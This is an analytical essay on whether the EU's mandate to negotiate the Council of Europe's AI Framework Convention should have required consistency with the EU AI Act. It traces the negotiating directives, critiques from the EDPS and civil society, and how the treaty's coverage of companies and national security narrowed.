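# Should the Council of Europe AI Convention have been held to consistency with the EU AI Act?

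## What was the EU told to negotiate, and what did consistency with the AI Act mean?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted it in May 2024. States that join commit to keeping activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union took part in the negotiations while still writing its own AI law, the AI Act, and wanted the convention to be consistent with it. CADE, a digital-policy project, reports in its notice *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* that the EU ratified the convention in May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău.

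The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, though its members include all 27 EU states as well as countries such as Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. It dates from 1949, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, notes that the Council of Europe's treaties on cybercrime and data protection also gained ground outside Europe. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, cited this wider reach when it made AI a priority in 2019, and later set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) to negotiate a treaty between 2022 and 2024. The Council of the EU is a different body, in which ministers of the 27 EU states pass EU laws and decide who negotiates treaties for the Union.

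The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every EU state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it to create a single market for AI and to protect against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and required "high-risk" systems to pass checks before being sold or used. It also required that people be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Other systems were subject only to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act places obligations on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI, whereas the convention places them on states, which must then give effect to them domestically.

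Five dates fix the order of events:

- **21 April 2021:** the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **30 June 2022:** the chair of the CAI puts forward a first text of the convention, the "zero draft".
- **21 November 2022:** the Council of the EU authorises the Commission to negotiate (the mandate).
- **17 May 2024:** the Committee of Ministers adopts the convention.
- **13 June 2024:** the EU adopts the AI Act.

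The Act was unfinished during nearly all of the talks. The CAI approved the convention's text at its meeting of 11 to 14 March 2024, and the Council of the EU did not approve the Act until 21 May, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024). For most of the negotiation, anyone checking the convention for consistency had to compare it with a bill that the European Parliament and the member states were still amending.

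### Why the Commission negotiated at all

The EU states had their own seats and votes in the CAI, but the Commission thought that EU law did not leave them free to negotiate for themselves. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (18 August 2022) argues from Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Where competence is exclusive, only the EU may legislate or conclude treaties.

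Under the Court of Justice's case law, an agreement can affect common rules if EU law already covers its field to a large extent. The court also considers future EU law that is foreseeable at the time. The AI Act was only a bill in 2022, but the Commission could cite it as foreseeable law. The bill clearly overlapped with the zero draft, since both dealt with the design, development and use of AI systems in the public and private sectors. The Commission also cited existing EU law on product safety, services, data protection and discrimination. It concluded that the EU should negotiate, and that its negotiator had to protect the uniformity of the EU's own AI rules.

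This reasoning gave the Commission a reason to want the convention to overlap with the Act. Its claim to speak for all 27 states was strongest on subjects the Act covered and weakest on those it did not, above all national security, which the EU treaties reserve to the member states.

The CAI started work before the EU had settled any of this. At the committee's second plenary, in September 2022, the Commission asked for more time to align the zero draft with the Act, and EU states could not negotiate individually until the Commission had its mandate. Global Partners Digital reports in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) that the CAI's November meeting was then postponed until 2023. The pause affected 27 of the committee's 46 voting members. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and other civil society groups protested that the EU had in effect suspended states that had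 already helped prepare the treaty. Hoxtell's interviewees said that Commission officials slowed the talks on purpose and that the real bargaining began only in spring 2023.

### The directives that the Commission proposed

Negotiating directives are numbered aims that the Council of the EU sets for the European Commission in a treaty negotiation. The Commission writes the first draft. Its draft for the convention, the *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), contains 24 directives, five of which matter most here.

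Directives 6 and 12 tied the convention to the Act. Directive 6, among the general objectives, called for a convention "compatible with the proposed artificial intelligence act". Directive 12, on substance, was stricter and called for provisions "fully compatible with the provisions of the proposed AI act". Under both, the negotiator had to take account of later changes to the bill, so if Parliament or the member states rewrote a clause of the Act in 2023, the standard for the convention changed too.

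Under Directive 13, the convention should let its parties protect people more than it required, and it should "in no way undermine" the level of protection in EU law. A treaty of this kind sets a minimum level of protection. The EU could keep stricter rules, while a country with weaker rules would have to raise them to the minimum. The directive did not specify how high that minimum should be.

Directive 14 called for proportionate rules for both public and private entities "across the AI value chain", meaning everyone from the developer of a system to the organisation that uses it. The Commission's opening position was therefore that the treaty should cover companies. The directive also called for rules that avoid needless burdens on companies and get stricter as the risk rises, as the Act's rules do.

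Directive 22 called for a disconnection clause, a provision that lets EU states go on applying EU law among themselves in matters the treaty covers. France and Germany, for example, would deal with each other under the AI Act but owe the convention's duties to a party outside the EU, such as Switzerland. The idea was not contentious, since Article 19 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) already contained such a clause. Under that article, EU states could apply EU rules to each other only without prejudice to the convention's object and purpose, and to its full application with other parties.

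The clause somewhat weakens the case for strict consistency. If EU law governs relations between EU states anyway, a mismatch between the treaty and the Act does less damage inside the Union. But EU states would still have duties to parties outside it, and a state could promise Switzerland something that the Act did not allow it to deliver.

In its *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that advises EU institutions on data protection, supported the aim of consistency with the AI Act. But it also wanted the convention to complement the Act with stronger rights.

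### Options A and B

Czechia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, responded to member states' September comments with two alternative versions of the mandate. They appear in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a note of 7 October. Options A and B both confined the Commission to matters of exclusive EU competence and named Article 114 TFEU, the single-market article on which the AI Act rests, as the legal basis. Both also rewrote directive 12 to say that the convention's provisions should be "fully consistent with the objectives and the provisions of the proposed AI act".

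The new wording replaced "compatible" with "consistent" and referred to the Act's objectives as well as its provisions. The Presidency described such edits only as clarifying how the two instruments would interact. In ordinary use, the new wording is more demanding. Two rules are compatible if nobody has to break one to obey the other, while consistency with a law's *objectives* suggests pursuing the same aims. But the change from "compatible" to "consistent" is weak evidence of a stricter requirement, because the Commission had used both terms loosely in August. It wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the convention should be "fully consistent" with EU law, but used "compatible" in its draft directives. Directive 6 also kept "compatible" in both options.

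The two versions parted company over scope:

| Point | Option A | Option B | Decision of 21 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 12 | Consistent with the Act's objectives and provisions | The same, "including as regards the scope" | Directives not printed with the decision |
| Recital reserving national security to member states | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clause on subjects that fall partly within member states' competence | Yes | No; a general duty to support the Commission | Yes |

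The Presidency explained that Option B would align the convention's scope with the AI Act's, so the convention should not deal with national security at all, because the Act did not. This would have narrowed the zero draft, whose Article 4 excluded only systems for national defence. Article 8 of the draft let parties restrict certain procedural rights in the interests of national security, where this was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The draft would therefore have covered an intelligence service's AI tools while allowing some secrecy. Option A kept national security in the treaty but reserved it to the governments. Neither option would have had the Commission write security rules on the governments' behalf.

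In August the European Commission had described its bill as excluding AI that serves exclusively military purposes, and had mentioned no wider exclusion for national security. Two months later the Presidency treated national security as outside the Act, presumably because it was working from the text that member states were then amending in the Council of the EU. Consistency "as regards the scope" therefore depended on which version of the Act was used, and the governments instructing the Commission were also helping to write the Act.

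Both options also moved the mandate somewhat towards human rights. Directive 7 now opened with the aim of full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas the Commission's version had begun with an "effective and future-proof regulatory framework". Directive 9 now opened with the Council of Europe's own standards.

### What the governments adopted, and what the Commission thought of it

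The Presidency produced a final compromise after further comments, and the telecommunications working party, made up of national officials, finished its work on the text on 27 October. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a procedural note of 11 November, identifies the text for adoption as document 14173/22, with the negotiating directives in an addendum.

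Ministers adopted it ten days later as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). The decision has the features of Option A. Under Recital 10, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, but a state's security measures do not release it from EU law. Article 2 requires the Commission and the member states to cooperate closely wherever a subject falls partly within the competence of each. The states kept their seats in the CAI, but under the recitals they were expected to support the EU's negotiator. Another recital allowed for the possibility that the convention would "set high international standards", which suggests that the governments did not want a minimal treaty.

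The published decision refers to the directives as an addendum (14173/22 ADD 1) without reproducing them, and no public copy appears to exist. The final wording of directive 12 is therefore unknown. The decision resembles Option A, but the directive may not, because the text went through another round of compromise after the two options.

The Commission accepted the mandate under protest. Its written statement of 16 November accompanies the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) and contains four objections:

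- The decision should not have named a substantive legal basis. Nobody could know the right one until the content of the treaty was clear, and the EU could not limit in advance what its treaty partners would raise.
- It was "legally incorrect" to confine the authorisation to exclusive competence. The Commission wanted authority over everything within the EU's powers, in case other subjects came up during the talks.
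- Any later change to the directives would need a proposal from the Commission.
- The clause on partly shared competence looked unnecessary, because the whole of the zero draft seemed to fall within EU competence.

The second and fourth objections are a little hard to reconcile. If the entire convention fell under exclusive competence, as the Commission believed it might, the limit it complained of would have made no difference. The Commission seems to have feared that the convention would expand during the talks into areas where member states could say the Commission's authority no longer applied. The Commission closed by reserving all its rights.

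The dispute over competence continued after the negotiations ended. In June 2024 the European Commission argued that the convention's scope "coincides" with that of the Act, so the EU had exclusive competence and it alone should become a party. MLex's *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* reported a clash with member states over who had the competence to sign. A later draft decision of the Council of the European Union (2025) made the more cautious claim that the two texts coincide "to a large extent".

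### Three things that consistency could mean

People who argued about consistency in these years often had different demands in mind. A treaty can meet one of these demands and fail another, and the zero draft provides good test cases.

Consistency could mean that the convention must not contradict the Act, so that an EU state could obey both. For example, Article 7 of the zero draft gave people a right to human review when AI made, or substantially informed, a decision affecting their rights. The Commission's bill put duties on providers and users of AI but gave the people affected no matching right. Even so, it seems a state could grant this review and still apply the Act. Directives 6 and 12, as the Commission first wrote them, required this level of consistency.

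Consistency in scope means that the convention may cover only what the AI Act covers. The zero draft fails this test if it covers any security service, even if the rule is mild and both texts would be easy to obey together. Option B explicitly asked for this kind of consistency.

Consistency could mean that the convention may give no more protection than the Act. The right to human review would fail this test, because it would have applied to AI systems of every risk level, including those the Act barely regulated. None of the public drafts of the mandate contains such a limit. If anything, directive 13 suggests the opposite, since it forbids the convention to weaken EU protection and sets no upper limit on what the convention may require.

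The distinction is less clear in practice because the Act harmonises national rules. According to the European Commission, it stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless it expressly allows them. The zero draft's Article 14 would have banned public authorities from using biometrics to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. Of these uses, the Commission's bill banned only real-time remote identification by police in public places, with exceptions. A state can usually obey both a loose rule and a strict one by following the strict one, but not if the loose rule forbids stricter ones. On such points, any treaty protection stronger than the Act's would contradict it, so a mandate to avoid contradiction also limits how far the treaty can protect people, whether or not anyone intended that.

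The EU's approach to the talks pushed in the same direction. Hoxtell's interviewees told him that EU officials knew compliance with the Act would satisfy the convention, and that this guided their whole negotiating posture. In June 2024 the Commission proposed that the EU implement the convention exclusively through the Act and other relevant EU law. A negotiator who wants to implement it that way has a reason to resist any clause that would require new legislation, even if the negotiating directives allow it.

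## What are the arguments for consistency and for going further?

The case for consistency rests partly on the rank of treaties in EU law. Article 216(2) TFEU makes agreements that the Union concludes binding on its institutions and member states. Gallo and Labus (2025) explain in *The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law* that such agreements rank above EU legislation but below the EU's primary law, which includes its founding treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to a summary of case C-366/10 by InforMEA, a United Nations legal database, the Court of Justice held that these agreements "prevail over acts of the European Union", which include the AI Act.

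A treaty stricter than the Act could therefore override it. For example, if the EU had joined a convention containing the zero draft's ban on biometric identification by public authorities, the ban would have overridden the Act's exceptions for police, whatever Parliament and the member states had decided.

A convention stricter than the AI Act would have been awkward for anyone relying on the Act. A police force could have followed the Act's rules and still lost in court. A company selling recruitment software across the EU would have had to comply with the Act while waiting to see how the EU or individual states met the extra treaty duties. There is also a democratic objection, because a strict convention would have let negotiators in Strasbourg reopen compromises that elected legislators had made. The European Parliament can amend an EU bill, but Article 218 TFEU gives it only a vote to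 accept or reject a treaty of this kind.

This ranking matters only in some cases, however, because a treaty clause can invalidate EU legislation only if it has direct effect, which roughly means that it is clear and unconditional enough for a court to apply without further legislation. A flat ban on biometric identification might well have had direct effect, while a general duty to respect human dignity probably would not. Gallo and Labus find that the Court of Justice has frequently denied direct effect to international agreements, and that the EU increasingly includes clauses in its agreements that exclude it. The Commission could have sought such a clause here. If the Act had then conflicted with the convention, it would have remained valid, but the EU would have been in breach of the convention until it changed the Act.

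The argument about companies has a similar weakness. The convention binds states, so a stricter treaty would have reached companies through legislation, and the EU could have kept a single set of duties by amending the Act. This would have been easiest while the Act was still being negotiated. The democratic objection also depends on timing. In 2022 legislators had not yet made the choices a treaty might override, but by March 2024 only formal approval of the Act remained.

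### The EDPS's case for complementing the Act

The Commission asked the EDPS to comment on its draft directives. In its reply of 13 October, *Opinion 20/2022* (2022), the EDPS supported consistency with the proposed Act, including later changes to the bill. It also said it would welcome provisions that complemented the Act by strengthening the rights of people affected by AI (paragraph 18).

The EDPS mainly criticised the directives' priorities. The first general directive and the first directive on substance both began with compatibility with EU single market law, an approach the EDPS called "market-centric". It acknowledged that this matched one of the Act's main objectives, but pointed out that the Council of Europe had a much broader remit. It wanted the general objectives to give more prominence to the rights of individuals and groups. Czechia's redraft of the week before had already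 partly done this.

The EDPS welcomed the plan to cover both public and private bodies, and recommended treating them alike unless EU law justified or required a difference. It regretted that the bill did not always do so. For example, the bill banned social scoring by public authorities but not by companies. If the convention set extra rules for the public sector, the EDPS wanted them to also apply to companies providing public or essential services.

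It also asked for several specific protections:

- minimum procedural safeguards for people affected by AI, such as loan applicants, asylum seekers and workers under automated management, with requirements for transparency, explainability and auditability;
- a list of banned uses, including social scoring by companies, automated recognition of faces or voices in public spaces, biometric sorting by ethnicity or sexual orientation, police predictions of who will offend, and most emotion recognition;
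- assessment of high-risk systems by a third party before they go on the market, with a new assessment after any significant change;
- supervisory authorities with powers to investigate, including access to databases, algorithms and source code.

The EDPS's opinion does not mention national security, so it did not ask for the convention to cover it. The closest passage is about policing and criminal justice, where the EDPS wanted the directives to take account of the people subject to AI systems as well as the interests of law enforcement.

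Some of these requests were easier to combine with consistency than others. Procedural safeguards would mostly have filled a gap in the bill, which did not refer to the individuals affected by AI systems. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, had called this omission a "blind spot" in 2021. Bans and third-party assessment were more difficult, because the bill allowed some uses that the EDPS wanted to prohibit and let many providers assess their own high-risk systems. The convention could have included those requests and stayed consistent with the Act only if the legislators had also changed the bill.

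The EDPS and the Board had asked the legislators for many of the same changes in their joint opinion of June 2021. A critic could say that the EDPS was using the treaty to get what it might fail to get in the Act, but it also had a legal reason for seeking bans in both texts. It argued that the practices on its list would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality, or even violate the essence of human dignity, and that the European courts could find them unacceptable. If so, primary law already forbade them and the Act could not validly permit them. The EDPS was predicting future judgments, and its prediction was probably safer for face recognition throughout public space than for every item on the list.

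### What critics wanted from the draft convention

Campaign groups objected to alignment with the Act from the start. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, published *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, in which it, CAIDP and other observers in the CAI replied to the EU's request for a delay in autumn 2022. They pointed out that the ministries working on the Act dealt mainly with the internal market, while those working on the convention were responsible for fundamental rights. They thought it "institutionally impossible" to align the two without diminishing the Council of Europe's role. This objection goes too far if alignment only means avoiding contradictions, but it is more convincing against making the convention's scope match the Act's.

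Campaigners made more specific demands in two later letters. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes a letter of 4 July 2023 in which the digital rights organisation Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP and others called for public human rights impact assessments, effective redress, independent oversight and limits on exemptions. By March 2024 the campaign had narrowed to two points. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), more than 90 organisations, including those three groups and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), asked the negotiators to cover companies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

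The EDPS, which belonged to the EU delegation alongside the Commission and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, published its own criticism on 11 March, as the CAI's last plenary opened. The EDPS (2024) warned that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity". It thought the provisions were so general that states would apply them differently, reducing legal certainty and making the playing field less level. Supporters of consistency also appealed to legal certainty, but mainly within the EU, where the Act could provide it whatever the treaty contained. The EDPS was concerned with legal certainty for companies and people in all the countries that might join the treaty.

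The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, had to give an opinion before ministers could adopt the treaty. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024) presented a committee's draft of that opinion with eleven proposed amendments. The Assembly adopted its opinion on 18 April by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* (2024). The last row of the table gives the committee's draft.

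| Who and when | Companies | National security | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS, October 2022 | Same approach as for public bodies, unless EU law justifies or requires a difference | No request | A list of prohibited uses |
| EDRi page, July 2023 letter | A "transversal" treaty, with no separate demand on companies | No blanket exemption | Clear criteria for prohibitions |
| ECNL page, March 2024 letter | Equal cover | No blanket exemption | No request |
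| EDPS, March 2024 | No limiting of scope to public authorities and those acting for them | No request | "Red lines" in the treaty itself |
| Ævarsdóttir, April 2024 | No amendment; Council of Europe states should choose to apply the treaty fully | Restrictions only where necessary | A duty to set up mechanisms for bans, moratoriums or limits |

On companies, the arguments for consistency with the Act and for stronger protection mostly supported the same position. AlgorithmWatch observed that the Act applied in principle to both the public and private sectors, unlike the treaty that some governments wanted. Negotiators who wanted the convention to match the Act therefore had good reason to include companies, and Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission opposed leaving them out. Ævarsdóttir added that, under the case law of the European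 Court of Human Rights, states must already protect people against abuses by private actors, so weaker treaty duties on companies would be inconsistent with obligations that all 46 members have. She proposed no amendment on the point only because she thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiations.

The arguments for consistency and for going further led to opposite conclusions on national security. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* notes that the national security exemption under discussion resembled the one in the AI Act. In a press release on the March letter, AlgorithmWatch warned that governments could use the exemption under discussion to shield face recognition in public spaces, AI at borders and the scanning of social media profiles.

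Ævarsdóttir's reply to the argument from consistency is persuasive. The EU's exclusion of security from the Act reflects, at least in part, its limited competences in national security. The Council of Europe, she wrote, does not have that limit, so as a human rights organisation it had no obvious reason to copy the exclusion. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108+, applies to data processing for national security, with exceptions. She proposed letting states restrict the AI convention where necessary for national security or defence, so long as they respected international law and democratic institutions.

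Defenders of an exemption could answer that the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply to security services. But that convention does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan or other non-European countries that might join the AI treaty, as CINGO, the conference of NGOs at the Council of Europe, pointed out in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). CINGO proposed either leaving national security out of the text or treating it as a ground for restricting rights if the restriction had a clear legal basis and was necessary and proportionate. Under the second option, secret services could still have kept operational secrets, but they would have had to justify each departure from the rules.

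The bans raised the sharpest conflict with the Act. A longer list of bans than the Act's would have overridden the Act wherever the treaty had direct effect, and would at least have required the EU to amend it. The committee's amendment avoided this problem. The draft obliged states only to assess whether they needed a ban or moratorium on uses they considered incompatible with human rights, and the committee wanted to oblige them to create a way of imposing one. The EU could probably have met this obligation by pointing to the Act's own prohibitions. But each state would still have decided which uses to prohibit, so the amendment would not have set the common red lines the EDPS wanted.

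The EDPS cited the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention and its protocol against human cloning as a precedent for such red lines. The organisation can therefore agree on outright bans, though states join the cloning protocol separately from the main treaty. The AI bans could likewise have been put in a protocol, so that states could join the convention without accepting them.

CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* urged ministers to accept the Assembly's recommendations before adopting the text, but they did not accept the main ones. The official summary on CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) shows that the adopted treaty still exempts national security and excludes defence, and that states need only assess whether bans are necessary.

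### Would a stricter treaty have protected more people?

Many governments feared that a demanding treaty would attract few parties. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU states, including Germany, France and Spain, valued wide participation over an ambitious text. This concern predated the EU's mandate. Stoyanova (2025) recounts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the committee that studied the treaty's feasibility in 2020 had suggested a looser "framework" convention, partly because states would be more willing to join one. The committee also thought detailed duties might be premature and could obstruct innovation.

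In the *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), the Software and Information Industry Association and its allies told the US government that binding duties on companies would constrain US lawmakers. They also feared that European states would use the treaty to discriminate against American firms. This opposition gave governments some reason to worry that Washington would refuse a stricter text. A lobbying letter cannot show that it would have, but the US government was itself pressing for flexibility in how the treaty treated companies.

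Campaigners replied that exceptions for reluctant states would do less damage than weaker rules for everyone. Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, which suggested that the United States seek a derogation from any provisions that conflicted with its law. She would have accepted an opt-out for companies under strict conditions, if full coverage had remained the default. Opt-outs would have made the convention less uniform but kept a higher standard for the countries willing to accept it. The need for broad participation therefore does not by itself justify a low minimum for all parties.

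A convention no stricter than the Act could still have been useful. It would have changed little for people in the EU, whom the Act was going to protect anyway. But 19 of the Council of Europe's members are outside the EU, and Global Partners Digital pointed out that the Act would apply to those countries only when an AI system had an impact within the EU market. Someone refused a benefit by a Turkish public authority's AI system, for example, could have gained a good deal from a treaty with the Act's level of protection.

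But governments seeking broad participation were prepared to go below that level. A vague treaty can be consistent with a detailed Act, because a state that obeys the Act will usually satisfy the treaty too. Stoyanova finds that the zero draft's specific rights, including access to records and human review, disappeared from the July 2023 draft. She argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, since courts can use the treaty's principles to develop human rights law. That may prove right over time, but a person challenging an automated decision would be better off with an explicit right to human review than with a principle that a court might later interpret as including one.

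The EDPS welcomed Directive 13, but it only left parties free to protect people more than the convention required, and none would have had to do so. A binding duty would have done more, even inside the EU, because Parliament and the member states can weaken the Act through ordinary legislation but cannot release the EU from a treaty obligation that way. Even a convention that only repeated the Act's main protections would have made them harder to remove. Without direct effect, though, people in the EU could not have relied on the convention to have a weakened Act struck down in court, and enforcement would have depended largely on pressure from the other parties.

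## Did consistency narrow the rules for companies and national security?

The treaty's coverage of companies and national security shrank between the zero draft and the final text. Consistency with the AI Act probably contributed to the national security exemption, because the Act also excludes national security. But it does not explain the weaker rules for companies, because the Act binds companies and the Commission fought to keep companies covered by the treaty, against the wishes of the United States and its allies.

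### How the scope clause changed

| Text | Companies | National security | National defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, June 2022 | States must treat them like public bodies | Inside the treaty, though states may restrict some rights | Outside |
| Working draft, July 2023 | No separate rule | Inside, with any exceptions that existing law allows | Inside, with the same exceptions |
| Draft of December 2023 | Three competing versions | Four competing versions | Outside |
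| Final text, May 2024 | States must address the risks but choose how | States need not apply the treaty | Outside |

The Council of Europe's zero draft required states to apply the convention to both public and private actors. Under Article 12, for example, states had to make the developers and users of risky systems take preventive measures.

By July 2023 the scope clause no longer mentioned public or private actors. Stoyanova treats this as the point when the drafters stopped regulating companies directly, but Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, which would include one used by an employer or a bank. The article was also only a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so it is weak evidence of what governments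 had agreed.

The draft of 18 December 2023 shows the governments' disagreements more clearly. It contained different versions of the clause, none of which left companies out altogether. One made no distinction between public and private actors. Under another, the convention would apply to public authorities and those acting for them, and states would be asked to take "appropriate steps" about other companies. Under a further version, states would be asked to address private-sector risks "progressively".

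The final text of Article 3 sets out these rules:

- **Public authorities and private actors working on their behalf:** each state must apply the convention to them.
- **Other private actors:** each state must address the risks and impacts of their AI activities. It declares, when signing or ratifying, whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It can change this declaration at any time.
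- **National security:** a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions.
- **National defence:** the convention does not apply.

The Convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

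The "other appropriate measures" for companies can be modest. In its explanatory report, a non-authoritative guide to the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says states do not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures. It expects states that choose this route to develop their approach over time. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the resulting legal uncertainty, given how much AI the private sector develops and deploys.

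The same article calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and misquotes it as protecting "national interests". The treaty's actual phrase is narrower: "national security interests". According to the Council of Europe's report, the convention still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when their intended use is unrelated to national security.

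The exemption for intelligence services, though, became looser in the last months of the talks. Three of the four versions in the December draft applied only to "essential" national security interests, and only if the activities complied with international law. Under those versions, a service that broke human rights law would have lost the exemption, and the convention would have applied to its AI. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which a court could read as an assumption rather than a condition. Hoxtell, relying on his civil society interviewee, counts the reference to human rights law as a victory for civil society. It looks like a small one, since all four December versions already referred to human rights law, most in stronger terms.

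### What drafts and interviews can show about causes

Stoyanova compared the published drafts with the 2020 feasibility study, the final treaty and its explanatory report. She found that the concrete level of protection fell during the negotiations, partly because the drafters chose to regulate companies only indirectly. Her comparison shows what changed and roughly when, but not who asked for each change. The documents from the CAI's ten plenary sessions do not give governments' positions, and the drafting group met in private. When she asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the committee's secretariat said they were not public.

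One change she describes is hard to attribute to consistency. The zero draft distinguished significant from unacceptable levels of risk, much as the Act sorts systems by risk. The revised draft of January 2023, which preceded the main bargaining, no longer had these levels. Removing them made the treaty less like the Act. A negotiator who wanted a close match would have had reason to keep them, although one who only wanted to avoid contradictions might have welcomed their removal.

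Hoxtell's November 2025 study offers some evidence of motives. He held seven online interviews in July and August 2025, more than a year after the talks ended. The interviewees were a government participant, two members of the CAI's Bureau, an AI expert, and one person each from the Commission, civil society and the private sector. He does not name them or give the government participant's country. The interviews are useful for learning how the talks worked, but seven people cannot represent 46 member states and the observers, and some may now remember events as neater than they were.

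Hoxtell numbers his interviews, so readers can see who supports each claim. His finding that Commission officials slowed the talks until they had a mandate rests on the Commission and civil society interviewees. It is fairly convincing, because a Commission official had little to gain from admitting to a delay that annoyed other delegations. The Commission interviewee also said that European negotiators accepted a looser text to get a more global treaty. The claim that compliance with the Act guided the EU's whole negotiating posture may be right, but it comes from the government participant and the two Bureau members, so it is other people's interpretation of the EU's motives.

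Leaked government comments on the zero draft provide some evidence from the time. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* published them with the draft, and cited a Euractiv report that the committee had excluded civil society from the drafting at Washington's request, to keep countries' positions private. The comments appear in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 8 September, more than two months before the EU had its mandate. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad" and doubted that several provisions were feasible, including the right to human review and the bans. Switzerland wanted the treaty to take account of the different responsibilities of public and private actors. Malta, an EU member state, asked for coherence between the AI laws that different bodies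 were drafting.

Japan's comments show that some of the pressure for a weaker text came from outside the EU and was unrelated to the Act. The right to human review and the outright bans did later disappear, but the comments do not prove that Japan caused this.

### Companies

According to Hoxtell, the United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector, including companies acting for public agencies. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could not promise rules for private companies when it had no power to impose them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. They favoured an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover companies only if a state chose to include them.

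The Commission wanted an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state chose to exempt them. It argued that AI could threaten human rights whoever used it. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a similar split, with Canada, Japan and the United States opposing the Commission.

Hoxtell goes a little too far in concluding that the opt-in won and describing the treaty as exempting most private-sector activities. Every state that joins must address the risks from companies. None can exempt itself, so in this respect the final clause is stricter than the opt-out, which would have allowed that. But the duty is weak, because voluntary measures may satisfy it. The Americans avoided binding rules for companies, and the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with the risks they pose.

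Consistency with the Act pushed the treaty towards covering companies more fully. The Commission and government interviewees both told Hoxtell that the opt-out was the model closest to the Act. But the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had already called in 2020 for a treaty covering private actors, and the zero draft included them five months before the EU had its mandate. The Act gave the Commission a further reason to defend a position that others in Strasbourg already held.

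The Act also made defeat easier for the Commission to accept, because it would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Businesses had similar reasons not to press hard. Hoxtell reports that US companies expected no new rules from the treaty, that European ones would have to comply with the Act anyway, and that private-sector attendance at the plenaries dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft. The EU was not negotiating for the people with most to lose, who lived in countries with no equivalent of the Act.

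### National security

The exclusion of national defence has no obvious source in the Act. It was in the zero draft, and the drafters took its final wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope.

The Act's influence is easier to trace on national security. Hoxtell recounts that the Commission's bill did not expressly exempt national security, and that member states insisted on keeping security and intelligence work outside the Act. The final Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Once this was settled, the Commission took the same position in Strasbourg. The Commission's interviewee said that the member states had given it no mandate to bring national security into the treaty.

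The United States wanted the convention to cover national security. According to the civil society interviewee, the US reasoned that any government could apply to join, and that rules for security agencies would keep out countries such as China that would not accept them. The government participant also described the US as reluctant to let states that respect human rights make exceptions for national security. The US eventually accepted that the EU and other states would not change their position. It had argued for a treaty that covered companies less, and national security more, than the Commission wanted.

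Even so, the wish for consistency may not have been decisive. The treaty could have covered intelligence services without contradicting the Act. An exemption was needed only if the treaty had to match the Act's scope, and the governments seem not to have adopted the version of the mandate that required this. The member states' wish to keep control of their security services would explain both the Act's exclusion and the treaty's exemption. They had their own seats in the CAI and could have accepted rules for those services there without involving the Commission, but they were unlikely to do so when they had just fought to keep the services out of the Act.

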